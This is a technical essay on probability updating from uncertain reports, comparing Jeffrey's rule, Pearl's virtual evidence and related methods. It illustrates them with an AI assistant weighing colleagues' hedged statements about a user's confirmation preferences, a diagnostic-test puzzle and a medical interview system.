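The same reasoning could serve as a safeguard for the assistant. Suppose its designers cap the likelihood ratio of any single message at 4 to 1, and let it stop asking about deletions only when it is at least 95% sure that E is false. The odds against E are currently 3 to 2, so one message can raise them to at most 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%, and the assistant would keep asking. If it adopted people's stated probabilities instead, it could stop asking after a single message that claimed 95% confidence that E is false.

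### Superconditioning

Diaconis and Zabell proved a more general result about when a learner's change of mind could have come from ordinary conditioning. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, restates and extends it. Suppose a learner moves from probabilities P to probabilities P′, and no proposition it can express would produce that change by conditioning. We can still ask whether someone could describe the possibilities in finer detail, give the old ones the same probabilities as before, and find in the finer description an event that does produce it. The answer is yes if and only if there is some number B such that

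P′(w) ≤ B × P(w) for every possibility w

When there are finitely many possibilities, this rules out only one thing, raising a probability from zero.

For the assistant's Jeffrey update to 0.8, the finer description needs just one extra distinction, between a message M arriving and not arriving. Give M a probability of 1 if E is true and 1/6 if it is false:

| | Prior | M arrives | M doesn't arrive |
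|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0 |
| E only | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| F only | 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.167 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.067 | 0.333 |
| **Total** | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The two right-hand columns add up to the old priors. Conditioning on M doubles the figures in its column, which gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.067 and 0.133, the same result as Jeffrey's rule. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 for M would give the same result, since their ratio is also 6:1. Pearl's imaginary observation is one way of building the finer description, and the theorem shows how widely this construction works.

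It works for bad updates too, including the assistant's jump to 97% confidence that the user doesn't want to be asked about anything. That jump raises no probability from zero, so a suitable event exists for it. Huttegger acknowledges that the events in the larger space may be mathematical artifacts with no evidential meaning. He argues that such a space is, at least at first sight, necessary for rational learning, but he doesn't claim that it is sufficient.

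The condition is more demanding when it covers all the changes a learner might make. Huttegger proves that a set of possible posteriors can come from conditioning on exactly one of several alternatives only if the prior is an average of them, weighted by the probability of each alternative. Suppose the assistant always adopts the colleague's number, and she always says either "80%" or "60%". No weighted average of 0.8 and 0.6 equals the assistant's prior of 0.4, so it can't be treating her messages as evidence in the ordinary sense. It knows that its probability will rise whatever she says, but leaves it at 0.4 until she speaks. If she always said "80%" or "20%", the policy would meet the condition if the assistant gave "80%" a probability of one third.

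Pearl's method has the same problem if designers choose ratios one message at a time. Suppose they assign 4:1 to "80%" and 3:2 to "60%", and again the colleague always says one or the other. Both messages would then have to be more probable if E is true than if it is false, which is impossible because their probabilities must add up to 1 in either case. The designers could fix this by allowing that she may say nothing, and counting her silence as evidence against E. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* gives another reason to consider the whole set of possible messages. If the pieces of virtual evidence that an agent considers possible form a partition, the agent can never expect to be worse off for updating on free evidence by Pearl's method.

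### Is virtual evidence ordinary Bayesian updating?

Some writers regard virtual evidence as ordinary conditioning. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (2013) argues that a system given likelihood ratios for virtual propositions is conditioning on a virtual condition. Munk and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about consistency. Pearl's method adds one variable and its likelihood to the learner's existing model, so a single joint distribution containing the model and the addition always exists. Jeffrey's rule does not guarantee such a distribution, because the new probabilities may conflict with the model.

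The opposing argument starts from the usual definition of conditional probability. The probability of E given M is the probability of both divided by the probability of M, so M must already be an event to which the learner assigns a probability. But the learner names an imaginary observation after the fact, never assigns it a probability, and takes the likelihood ratio from outside the model. Bayes' theorem normally follows from the definition, but here the learner uses the theorem where the definition doesn't apply.

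An easy reply is to add M to the set of events, with any two likelihoods that have the right ratio, which makes the arithmetic correct. But if the learner first decides how much to change its mind and then adds an event to match, it hasn't used Bayes' rule to decide on the change. Superconditioning can't help here, since it supplies a matching event for almost any change. Huttegger points out that others can usually judge whether someone was right to condition on a proposition she can express, but they can't when the evidence is hidden.

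According to Huttegger, the philosopher David Lewis recommended conditioning to an idealized reasoner who never mistakes her evidence and so can only lose by hedging, and regarded Jeffrey's rule as advice for fallible people. Huttegger thinks superconditioning weakens this contrast, because a person who uses Jeffrey's rule sensibly has an ideal counterpart who makes the same changes by conditioning. He also describes a model from Brian Skyrms in which both kinds of updating happen in one machine. An engineer sees the machine's probabilities shift with no proposition to explain them, but in the machine language, which the engineer can't read, the machine is conditioning on definite inputs.

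For an assistant that reads messages, the main question in the dispute is where the 4:1 comes from. The colleague's message is a real event, so the assistant can assign it probabilities in advance. If the assistant's designers had recorded how often she writes "about 80% sure" when the claim is true and how often when it is false, they could calculate the ratio from those records, and the update would be ordinary conditioning on the message. If someone reads the message and types in 4:1 because it seems about right, the calculation has the same form, but the ratio is as much a matter of judgement as Jeffrey's 0.8.

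## Working out what a hedged statement means

"I'm about 80% sure" can become a new probability of 0.8 or a likelihood ratio of 4:1, and neither rule tells the learner which translation to use. Munk and colleagues argue that the choice depends on what the statement describes. They take each statement literally, ask what its uncertainty is about, and match it to a method:

| What the statement describes | How the colleague might put it | Method |
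|---|---|---|
| How probable the claim is, given evidence the learner hasn't seen | "From what I know of her, there's an 80% chance she wants to be asked." | Jeffrey's rule |
| How well each possibility explains the evidence | "What she told me is four times as likely from someone who wants to be asked." | Virtual evidence |
| How often something happens while the hidden cause stays the same | "When she gets the choice, she ticks 'ask me first' 80% of the time." | Distributional evidence |

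Distributional evidence, a newer method from 2021, treats a whole pattern of frequencies as one observation. The 80% in that row is how often the user ticks the box, not a measure of doubt, and the colleague may have counted the ticks and be certain of the figure. The uncertainty is about the underlying preference that makes the user tick the box on some days and not on others.

Hardly anyone speaks in likelihood ratios, so a literal reading puts nearly every ordinary hedge in the top row, including the colleague's "I'm about 80% sure she would want that". This is awkward if the colleague based the 80% on one remark plus a general impression of what people like. The assistant then needs only the strength of the remark, and has to remove the colleague's prior from the figure to get it. Munk and colleagues allow for disagreement about such cases. They say that their definitions aren't fundamental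 truths, and that the long dispute over rules is really about which model of the situation to use.

### Which announcements a learner can adopt

Reading a statement as a probability of the claim doesn't guarantee that the learner can coherently adopt it. Munk and colleagues prove a condition for this. Write y for the uncertain quantity, ζ for whatever lies behind the source's statement, and q(y | ζ) for the probability the source announces. Jeffrey's rule is consistent with the learner's model only if there are likelihoods p(ζ | y) for which

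q(y | ζ) = p(ζ | y) p(y) / Σ p(ζ | y) p(y)

holds for every announcement the source might make, where the sum runs over the possible values of y. In other words, the learner must be able to reach each announced probability from its own prior by Bayes' rule.

The condition limits how often the assistant can expect to hear a confident message. Suppose it plans to give E, the claim that the user wants it to ask before deleting files, a probability of 0.8 whenever the colleague says "80%". It must then think that E is true in 80% of the cases in which she says so. The probability that she says "80%" and E is true can't exceed the assistant's prior for E, which is 0.4, so the probability that she says "80%" can't exceed 0.4/0.8, or 50%. For "95%", the limit is about 42%. If the assistant knows that the colleague sounds confident about nearly everything, it can't plan to take her figures at face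 value while keeping its prior of 0.4.

Another part of the theorem gives a quicker test, based on variance, a measure of spread:

Var[y] ≥ average of Var[y | ζ]

A particular message may leave a learner less certain, but a coherent learner can't expect messages to do so on average. For a yes-or-no claim with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), so the assistant's prior for E has a variance of 0.24. If a colleague always says "50%", adopting her figure fails this test because it would always raise the variance to 0.25. If she says only "80%" or "60%", adopting her figures passes, with variances of 0.16 and 0.24, although Huttegger's condition has already ruled it out. The test can therefore detect an incoherent policy, but a policy that passes may still be incoherent.

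Munk and colleagues admit that the full condition is usually too hard to check in a realistic model. They suggest that a learner that does find a conflict may do better to revise its model or look for better evidence, even though Jeffrey's rule will still produce an answer. For the assistant, a conflict would mean that its 0.4 is wrong for this user or that the colleague's numbers don't mean what they appear to.

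### When the choice of rule matters

Munk and colleagues test how much a wrong reading distorts a learner's conclusion, using a simple problem with normal distributions. The learner wants to know a quantity x that it can't see. A related quantity y is usually close to x, and a source announces a value for y with a margin of error. The table gives two of their settings, with results calculated from the formulas for Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence. Each figure after "±" is a standard deviation.

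| | Informed prior | Vague prior |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's prior for x | 1 ± 1 | 0 ± 5 |
| Typical gap between y and x | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Source's announcement about y | 2 ± 1 | 2 ± 0.5 |
| **x by Jeffrey's rule** | 1.92 ± 0.96 | 1.98 ± 0.70 |
| **x by virtual evidence** | 1.48 ± 0.72 | 1.96 ± 0.70 |

With the vague prior, the two results look identical on a graph because the learner knew so little about x that its prior hardly affects the answer. The two rules agreed about E for a similar reason when the assistant started at 0.5. With the informed prior, the learner already knew about as much as the source, and the rules treat that knowledge differently. Jeffrey's rule replaces what the learner believed about y and leaves the learner almost as uncertain about x as before. Virtual evidence combines the learner's prior with the source's information, so the estimate lands about halfway between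 the two and the uncertainty shrinks.

This suggests that the choice matters most for assistants that know a good deal already, such as one that has served thousands of users.

Their falling-ball experiment shows a more serious error. A student times a ball dropped from one metre at 0.43 seconds to work out g, the acceleration due to gravity. The student trusts the time to within 0.03 seconds and allows another 0.005 seconds for air resistance and other neglected effects. Since g = 2/t² for a one-metre drop, times between 0.40 and 0.46 seconds correspond to values of g between 12.5 and 9.5 m/s². Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence give different distributions, but the true value of 9.81 is well within the range of both. Distributional evidence gives it almost no probability, because that method treats the distribution of times centred on 0.43 as exactly known. The only remaining source of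 error is then the 0.005 seconds, which puts the true time of about 0.45 seconds more than four standard deviations away.

The same method would be right if the student had a very accurate clock but a shaky stand, dropped the ball many times and reported how the times varied. The colleague's "80%" is ambiguous in the same way. If she means that the user ticks the box 80% of the time, but the assistant takes the figure as her confidence, it will treat her report of a settled habit as a guess.

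In another of their experiments, a misreading affected some conclusions but not others. They simulated seven passes of a planet in front of its star, with an error of 20 minutes on each recorded time. All three methods agreed about the shape and orientation of the orbit, but Jeffrey's rule gave a clearly different period. An assistant could likewise misread a message in a way that hardly changes its beliefs about emails but badly distorts its beliefs about files.

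Munk and colleagues set up all three experiments so that Jeffrey's rule was the correct one. The results show how much harm a misreading can do, but not how often people who give a percentage mean it in Jeffrey's sense.

### One patient or many

A similar ambiguity arises when there are several pieces of evidence, even if each one is definite. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (Jacobs, 2024) poses a problem about a disease that 5% of people have. A test is positive for 90% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and negative for 60% of people without it (its specificity). The task is to find the probability that someone has the disease after three tests give two positives and one negative.

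The prior odds are 1 to 19. A positive result multiplies them by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, for a probability of 10.6%. A negative result multiplies them by 0.1/0.6, or one sixth, for a probability of 0.9%. Under Jeffrey's rule, the learner averages these two answers in proportion to the results:

2/3 × 10.6% + 1/3 × 0.9% = 7.3%

Under Pearl's method, the learner multiplies the ratios, which gives 2.25 × 2.25 × 1/6 = 0.84. The odds therefore fall slightly, and the probability of disease drops to 4.3%, whereas the other rule raises it given the same three results.

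This is because the problem doesn't specify who took the tests. If three strangers took one each, two of them have a 10.6% chance of being ill, the third has a 0.9% chance, and a person picked at random from the three has a 7.3% chance. If one patient took all three, the results are about a single fact and the learner should multiply their likelihoods. Jacobs calls Jeffrey's approach epidemiological and Pearl's clinical.

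He also argues informally for the higher figure. Before any tests, the learner expects 42.5% to be positive, so two positives out of three is more than it expected and should make disease more probable. This argument is reasonable for a group but fails for a single patient. Someone with the disease would get exactly two positives out of three 24% of the time, and someone without it 29% of the time. An ill patient should usually test positive all three times, so one negative is stronger evidence against the disease than two positives are for it.

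Jacobs sent the problem to about a hundred colleagues in AI and medical statistics. He told them not to ask for clarification but to explain how they had interpreted it, and 17 replied. He also asked how probable the three results were in the first place. The answer again depends on who took the tests, and is 31.2% for three strangers and 28.6% for one patient. The AI researchers mostly assumed throughout that one patient took all three tests. The medical statisticians mostly gave the figure for three strangers, but nobody then used Jeffrey's rule to update, and three of them switched to Pearl's rule.

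Learning from evidence should normally make that evidence look more probable in hindsight, and it does under either approach if the learner sticks to it. But someone who switches, calculating for strangers and updating as if for one patient, finds that the probability of the results falls from 31.2% to 30.8%. Jacobs rightly warns that 17 replies are too few for general conclusions. Still, if specialists can mix the two readings without noticing, the designers of an assistant probably can too.

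A more accurate test makes the gap much wider. Jacobs and Stein (2023), in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*, raise the specificity to 95%, keep everything else the same, and get 64% with Pearl's method and 33% with Jeffrey's rule. They also consider a single test whose result is uncertain, with two-to-one odds that it was positive, and virtual evidence gives 9%. A record that reads "positive: 67%" could therefore support any of the three answers, depending on how someone arrived at the 67%.

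Jacobs and Stein then imagine 3,000 tests with the same proportion of positives. Pearl's answer rises to almost 100%, while Jeffrey's stays at 33% because it depends only on the proportions. If all the tests are of one patient, Pearl's answer is correct as long as the test's errors are independent. But if each test is of a different person, 33% is hard to defend. With this test, about 73% of a group would have to be ill for two thirds of them to test positive, so an epidemiologist would conclude that the original 5% didn't apply to these people. A single application of Jeffrey's rule still uses the 5% for each of them, however many test positive.

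### A group of raters and one person asked again

AI developers face the same choice when they collect human judgements. Suppose the assistant receives two "yes" answers and one "no" on whether it should ask before deleting files, and each answer is four times as likely to be given if it is true as if it is false.

If all three answers are about this user, they are evidence about the same preference. One "yes" cancels the "no", which leaves a likelihood ratio of 4:1 and raises the probability of E from 0.4 to 0.73. This holds even if the answers come from different people. Three colleagues who each know the user are like three tests on one patient, as long as their mistakes are independent.

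If three different users answered for themselves, there are three preferences to learn about. The assistant should give each "yes" user a probability of 0.73 and the "no" user 0.14, for an average of 0.53. Multiplying would be wrong here, since one person's wish to be asked doesn't contradict another's wish to be left alone.

The difference grows with the number of answers. With 200 "yes" and 100 "no" answers about one user, the assistant can be practically certain of E. The same answers from 300 users about themselves show that people differ. Given the error rate, about 78% of them would have to want confirmation for two thirds to say "yes", and the assistant should use that figure as its new prior for the next user. If a developer treated these answers as evidence about a single preference, the assistant would become certain that everyone wants confirmation and would always ask for it,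 even from the minority who don't want to be asked.

Some rating questions have one correct answer, while others depend on taste. If raters are checking whether a summary contains a factual error, disagreement means that somebody is mistaken, and more raters should bring the learner closer to certainty. If they are choosing the friendlier of two greetings, a 70–30 split may reflect only a difference in taste. Many rating tasks involve both, and the learner can't tell from the split alone how much of it is error and how much is taste.

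Repeated answers from one person can also be hard to interpret. Someone who says "yes" seven times out of ten may have a fixed preference and sometimes click the wrong button. If so, the ten answers together are strong evidence of what she wants. Or her preference may depend on the files: she may want confirmation for photographs but not for old downloads. The ten answers then describe a pattern, like the varying times from the shaky stand, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would make the assistant confident of a rule she doesn't hold. The assistant should instead split the question by type of file.

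### From words to numbers

So far the reporter has supplied a number. More often she says "I think so" or "probably", and the learner has to find the number as well as decide what to do with it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined earlier studies to get average human readings of 115 such expressions, with an average of 336 ratings for each. Some of them are:

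| Expression | Average human reading | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| "I think" | 0.63 | 1.7:1 |
| "likely" | 0.655 | 1.9:1 |
| "sure" | 0.83 | 4.9:1 |
| "very likely" | 0.853 | 5.8:1 |
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 11.5:1 |

The ranking isn't entirely reliable. It puts "absolutely certain" at 0.92, the same as "almost certain". The underlying studies used different methods, from direct percentages to rating scales, and the conversion between them can't be exact.

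The odds column shows that misreading a hedge matters most when the expression is strong. If someone means 0.70 by "I think" and the listener assumes 0.63, the listener's odds are 1.7:1 instead of 2.3:1, a small difference. If someone means 0.97 by "almost certain" and the listener assumes 0.92, the listener's odds are 11.5:1 instead of 32:1. A learner that uses the odds as a likelihood ratio should therefore be especially careful with the strongest expressions.

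An average also hides disagreement between speakers, which is worst for "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes a review of 20 studies in which people split into two groups, one taking "possible" to mean a chance near zero and the other a chance near 50%. The average, about 37%, represents neither group well. The paper also summarises research showing that people translate negative expressions such as "unlikely" less precisely than positive ones. A listener can't work out the value of one expression by subtracting the value of its opposite from 100%, because people's average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%.

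Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions, ten times per expression. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but generally gave higher numbers. The largest gap was again for "possible", which averaged about 51. Suppose the colleague writes, "It's possible she'd want that." An assistant that adopts 51% raises E from 0.40 to 0.51, while one that adopts the human average lowers it to 0.37. Neither change seems justified, since the colleague may only mean that it can't be ruled out.

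Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stands for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average. GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap model, was off by almost 27 points, which is worse than ignoring the word and always answering 50 (an average error of 25). Asking models to explain their answers generally made each one more consistent but increased the differences between them. However, it made GPT-5.4-nano more erratic about "impossible", and in one explanation the model reversed the scale and arrived at 90%.

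Those tests used words on their own, but in a real message a hedge is attached to a statement on which the learner already has a view. Petridis and colleagues report a finding by Belem and colleagues that language models read the same expression as a higher probability when they believe the statement it is attached to. People do this too, but much less. An assistant that already gave E a high probability would therefore read the colleague's "likely" as stronger than she meant it. If it then combined that reading with its prior, it would count the prior twice, once in interpreting her word and once in updating.

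The strength of a hedge as evidence also depends on who uses it. Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer science questions with verbal hedges, then fitted a number to each expression to best predict which answers were right. The fitted values were 0.71 for "I think", 0.68 for "almost certain" and only 0.36 for "very likely". These figures describe GPT-4o's record when it uses the words, not how it interprets them when other people use them. A listener using the human averages would have trusted "very likely" far more than "I think", although "I think" was the better sign of a correct answer from GPT-4o.

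The fitted number for "likely" was 0.000, which presumably rests on very few cases, since no plausible speaker is wrong every time they use the word. The fitted numbers still worked better than the human averages on a set of school mathematics problems. They gave GPT-4o's right answers a higher score than its wrong ones about 60% of the time, compared with 41% for the human averages and 50% for guessing.

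A designer who kept a similar record of the colleague's hedges would still have to adjust for how often her claims are true overall before calculating likelihood ratios from it. The main obstacle is a lack of data. Duan et al. had hundreds of questions with known answers, but few colleagues make hundreds of predictions about one person's file settings.

### A working system for patients' hedges

*MoBayes*, the medical interview system from Kesmen and colleagues, shows what happens when designers fix the translation in advance. Once a language model (the parser) has turned the patient's reply into a value, such as "yes" or "no", and a confidence label, a separate program updates the probability of each disease d:

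new probability of d ∝ old probability of d × [c × P(value | d) + (1 − c)]

Here P(value | d) is the chance that a patient with disease d has the recorded value, and c is the label's weight. The sign ∝ means the program rescales the results to total 1.

In terms of virtual evidence, the reply favours the recorded value over any alternative by 1 to 1 − c:

| Label | Weight c | When the system uses it | Ratio for the recorded value |
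|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | 1.00 | Clear answers such as "yes", "no" or "definitely" | Certainty |
| likely | 0.80 | Answers that need some interpretation | 5:1 |
| uncertain | 0.50 | "I think so", "maybe", "not sure" | 2:1 |
| unlikely | 0.25 | Answers only partly related to the question | 4:3 |
| very unlikely | 0.05 | Almost no information, or contradictory answers | 20:19 |

Suppose two diseases are equally probable, and one causes fever in 90% of patients and the other in 20%. A clear "yes" to a question about fever makes the first disease 4.5 times as probable as the second. "I think I had a fever" gets a weight of 0.5, which averages each fever rate with 1 to give 0.95 and 0.60, so the first disease becomes only about 1.6 times as probable.

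The ratio in the last column can never fall below 1:1, so "unlikely" can't count against the value it qualifies. If the parser recorded a fever as "yes, unlikely", the program would treat the reply as weak evidence of fever, favouring the first disease by about 1.2:1. A symptom loses support only when the parser records "no". If a patient says "I probably didn't have one" and the parser records "no, likely", the reply favours the second disease by 3:1, as it should.

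This is consistent with how Kesmen and colleagues define the weight, which is the system's confidence that it extracted the right value, not the probability that the patient had the symptom. But the label's name could mislead the parser. A patient who says "a fever is unlikely" has given a fairly clear answer. If the parser copies "unlikely" into the label and records the value as "yes", her denial becomes mild support for a fever. The instructions reduce this risk by requiring the parser to classify the answer before assessing confidence. Names such as "weak" and "very weak" would be safer.

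The top of the scale has a different problem: a clear answer gets a weight of 1, so the program treats the finding as certain even though the patient may be sure but wrong. This would be a poor rule for the colleague, because her "definitely" would move E to 1 and no later message could change it. Her "I think she'd want that" would get a more sensible ratio of 2:1 and move E from 0.40 to 0.57. That is close to the 0.53 we get if we convert the human average of 0.63 to odds and use those as the ratio.

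The whole system performs well in simulated interviews. With GPT-5.4-nano as the parser, its top diagnosis was right in 82 of 100 cases from a large synthetic data set, compared with 60 for the best earlier system. But on another benchmark it got 70 right and a rival got 80. In a 50-case comparison, it got 78% right at about 1.4 cents per patient, while the much larger GPT-5.4 working alone got 60% right at about 20 cents. Some of that advantage came from disease statistics based on about a million training records. When Kesmen and colleagues replaced these statistics with estimates from GPT-5.4, and tested on patients also generated from GPT-5.4's estimates, the two were roughly level at 70% and 72%.

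When the simulated patients were distrustful and gave little away, GPT-5.4-nano on its own offered a diagnosis in only 36% of cases, while *MoBayes* with the same model did so in 96%. Both were right in nearly nine out of ten of the cases they diagnosed. *MoBayes* achieved this even though its parser did worse than always giving the same answer in the tests by Petridis and colleagues. This may be partly because the parser never has to produce a number. Simple pattern matching handles the clearest replies, and for the rest the model only chooses from five labels.

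Interpretation was still the most common source of error. Kesmen and colleagues examined 83 wrong diagnoses across six parsers. In 41 of them, the system had recorded more than two symptoms that weren't in the patient's profile, and 16 involved diseases that its medical statistics couldn't separate. Better parsers made fewer of these mistakes, even though the updating program stayed the same.

None of this shows that 0.50 is the right weight for "I think so". The average weight in the tests was about 0.9, so the system treated most replies as nearly certain. GPT-5.4-nano also played the patients in the main experiments, so the few hedges came from a language model. Setting the weight properly would require records of real patients' hedges.

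## When the order of reports changes the result

Suppose a second colleague also writes to the assistant, "I'm about 60% sure she'd want you to ask before sending emails." The first colleague's message, about files, concerns E, and the second concerns F. Neither colleague has seen the other's message, so the order in which the assistant reads the messages should not matter.

If the assistant adopts each figure as it reads it, the order affects the result anyway. Adopting 0.8 for E raises F to 0.67, as before. Adopting 0.6 for F then brings F back down and pulls E down to 0.78. In the reverse order, adopting 0.6 for F raises E to 0.44, and adopting 0.8 for E then raises F to 0.74. If the assistant instead reads the messages as likelihood ratios, 4:1 for E and 3:2 for F, it gets the same answer both ways, as Pettigrew and Weisberg show with these same numbers:

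| | Prior | Adopt 0.8 for E, then 0.6 for F | Adopt 0.6 for F, then 0.8 for E | Ratios, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 18/29 = 0.62 |
| E only | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 4/29 = 0.14 |
| F only | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 3/29 = 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 4/29 = 0.14 |
| **P(E)** | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 22/29 = 0.76 |
| **P(F)** | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 21/29 = 0.72 |

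The difference could easily matter in practice. Suppose the assistant asks before sending emails whenever F is at least 70% probable. If it adopts stated figures, it will ask if it reads the message about files last, and send without asking if it reads the message about emails last.

The effect is stronger when both messages are about the same claim. If one colleague puts E at 80% and another puts it at 60%, an assistant that adopts each figure as its own probability ends at whichever it read last. Munk and colleagues describe this as the later evidence overwriting the earlier. If the assistant instead treats the reports as likelihood ratios of 4:1 and 3:2, it ends at 0.80 in either order. The 60% report then raises the probability of E, provided that colleague's information is independent of the other's.

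### Why multiplication gives one answer

Under Pearl's method, each message multiplies the rows of the table by fixed weights. The message about files multiplies them by 4, 4, 1 and 1, and the message about emails by 3, 2, 3 and 2. The combined weights are 12, 8, 3 and 2 in either order. Dividing by the total after each step doesn't affect the proportions. Jacobs proves that order doesn't matter in general by representing the evidence as a collection that records how often each item occurs but not the order of the items.

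Conditioning on the messages also gives the same result in either order, even if one message changes how much weight the other should get, because the assistant ends up knowing that both arrived.

Jeffrey updates sometimes commute too. Diaconis and Zabell proved that adopting fixed figures gives the same result in both orders exactly when neither update disturbs the probabilities that the other sets, a condition they named Jeffrey independence. For the assistant, this would mean that E and F were unrelated, so moving E to 0.8 would leave F at 0.50. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) gives a similar warning that order might matter in a system that ranks possibilities by how surprising they would be, if the two propositions depend on each other. Jeffrey independence is little help to the assistant, which used Jeffrey's rule in order to carry a change in E over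 to F.

Another way to avoid the order effect is to apply both figures at once. Munk and colleagues describe a method by Valtorta, Kim and Vomlel that finds the distribution closest to the old one, by Kullback–Leibler divergence, in which every reported variable has its reported probability. For the two messages this gives rows of 0.55, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.15, with E at exactly 0.80 and F at exactly 0.60. This seems right if the colleagues share the same information and know so much more than the assistant that it should defer to them on both questions. The method doesn't work when two people give different figures for E, since no distribution fits both. Munk and colleagues suggest blending such figures into one before updating, which with equal weights would put E at 0.70.

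### Field's parameter and Wagner's theorem

Adopting 0.6 raises the probability of F from 0.50 if the assistant reads the message about emails first, but lowers it from 0.67 if the assistant reads that message second. The same sentence therefore counts as evidence for F in one order and against F in the other.

The Bayes factor of an update, which is the new odds divided by the old odds, measures this:

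| Message | Bayes factor if the assistant reads it first | Bayes factor if it reads it second |
|---|---|---|
| "80% sure" of E | 6 | 5.1 |
| "60% sure" of F | 1.5 | 0.75 |

In 1978 Hartry Field proposed to specify the Bayes factor, usually written β, and let the new probability follow from it:

P′(E) = β P(E) / [β P(E) + P(not E)]

The learner then carries the change to its other beliefs by Jeffrey's rule. Updates with fixed values of β commute because the learner only multiplies by them, and the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. Field used the logarithm of β, so that zero meant no effect and successive effects added up. He was thinking of sense experience, and took the parameter to measure the direct effect of a stimulus. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeating the same stimulus would then drive the probability towards 1. Pettigrew and Weisberg suggest interpreting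 β as the odds that the observer's sensory evidence would support if she had no prior opinion.

Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, showed that this is very nearly the only way to make Jeffrey updates commute. If each report has the same Bayes factor in both orders, the final beliefs are the same. Conversely, if the final beliefs are the same, the Bayes factors must have been the same, as long as all four rows of the table have some probability. (Wagner's own condition is slightly weaker.)

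Conversely, if both orders produce the same final table, the update on E must have the same Bayes factor in each. An update on F multiplies the two rows in which F is true by the same number, so it can't change the ratio between them. Any change in that ratio must therefore equal the Bayes factor of the update on E. In the table, "E and F" and "F only" start at 0.3 and 0.2, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio rises to 9 in one order, a Bayes factor of 6, and to about 7.6 in the other, a Bayes factor of about 5.1.

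The argument applies only when the reports are about two different claims. If both reports are about E, only the product of their Bayes factors affects the result. A learner whose probability for E goes from 0.4 to 0.8 to 0.7 ends with the same beliefs as one whose probability goes from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.7, even though the Bayes factors differ at each step.

Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, traces the worry about order to two assumptions. He accepts the first, that identical learning should lead to identical final beliefs, but calls the second, that identical learning means arriving at identical new probabilities, "profoundly mistaken". Carnap had already made this objection to Jeffrey in the 1950s, on the grounds that a new probability also reflects what the learner believed before. Chan and Darwiche later gave the same reason.

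According to Wagner, Jeffrey made a mistake when he tried to simplify Field's analysis by using the ratio of new to old probabilities instead of the ratio of new to old odds. In the assistant's example, when the message about emails comes second, adopting 0.6 multiplies the probability of F by 0.9 and that of not F by 1.2. If the assistant applies the same multipliers to its original 0.5 and 0.5, it gets 0.45 and 0.60, which add up to 1.05 instead of 1. Jeffrey noticed the problem and fixed it by dividing by the total. After that fix, only the ratio between the multipliers stays the same across the two orders, and this ratio is again the Bayes factor.

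An assistant can therefore use Jeffrey's rule and still reach the same result in either order. Suppose it gives each message the Bayes factor that message would have had if it had come first, 6 for the one about files and 1.5 for the one about emails. It then ends with E at 0.83 and F at 0.75, whichever message it reads first. But it can no longer copy figures from the messages, because when it reads the one about emails second, it has to set F to 0.75 even though the message gives "60%".

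### Lange's defence, and whether it covers speech

Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, argued that Jeffrey's rule does nothing wrong when the order changes the result, because swapping the adopted numbers doesn't swap the experiences behind them. Consider two people who each glimpse a tablecloth and end up 60% confident that it is green. One started at 30%, so that glimpse favoured green, while the other started at 90%, so that glimpse favoured blue. The same number can therefore follow from different experiences. A rule should give the same result when the same information arrives in a different order, but swapping the numbers changes the information as well as its order, so the different result is not a counterexample.

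Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, replies that this defence concedes too much. In ordinary conditioning, the input is the information itself. "She switched on confirmation" means the same whether the assistant learns it in the morning or the afternoon. If Lange is right, the meaning of an input to Jeffrey's rule, such as 0.6, depends on what the learner believed just before. Cassell concludes that the framework is defective because it either fails to commute its inputs or has the wrong kind of input.

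The reply seems correct, but like Schwarz's complaint about unexplained inputs, it only counts against the rule as a full account of learning.

Lange's defence is much weaker for testimony. Nobody can check that a glimpse that moved one observer from 30% to 60% was exactly the same as another observer's, but two emails can swap places without a word changing. An assistant that adopts 0.6 for F in both orders has received the same messages from the same people, so it can't attribute the different results to different evidence. Lange's point remains useful only as advice that the same words may call for a different new probability depending on what the assistant already believes.

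Adopting 0.6 would be reasonable, however, if the second colleague had read the first one's message, and knew everything else the assistant knew, before she wrote "60%". Her figure would then take the earlier message into account. She might have written a different one without it, so swapping the two messages would describe a different situation, just as Lange says about experiences.

### Splitting the difference or multiplying

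The assistant might prefer to treat the colleague's 80% as an opinion and seek a fair compromise by averaging it with its own 40%, which gives 60%. Pettigrew and Weisberg call this linear pooling. They ask what happens when a learner pools opinions with one person about one claim, updates its other beliefs by Jeffrey's rule, and then does the same with another person about another claim.

Order still matters when the assistant averages, but less than when it adopted the figures outright. If it pools on E first, it ends with E at 0.60 and F at 0.59. If it pools on F first, it ends with E at 0.61 and F at 0.63. The results differ because the Bayes factor again depends on the starting probability. Averaging with 80% multiplies the odds on E by 2.25 if the assistant starts at 0.40, but by a different amount if an earlier message has already moved it to 0.42.

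The alternative is multiplicative pooling. Write P for the assistant's probabilities and Q for the colleague's:

new P(E) = P(E) Q(E) / [P(E) Q(E) + P(not E) Q(not E)]

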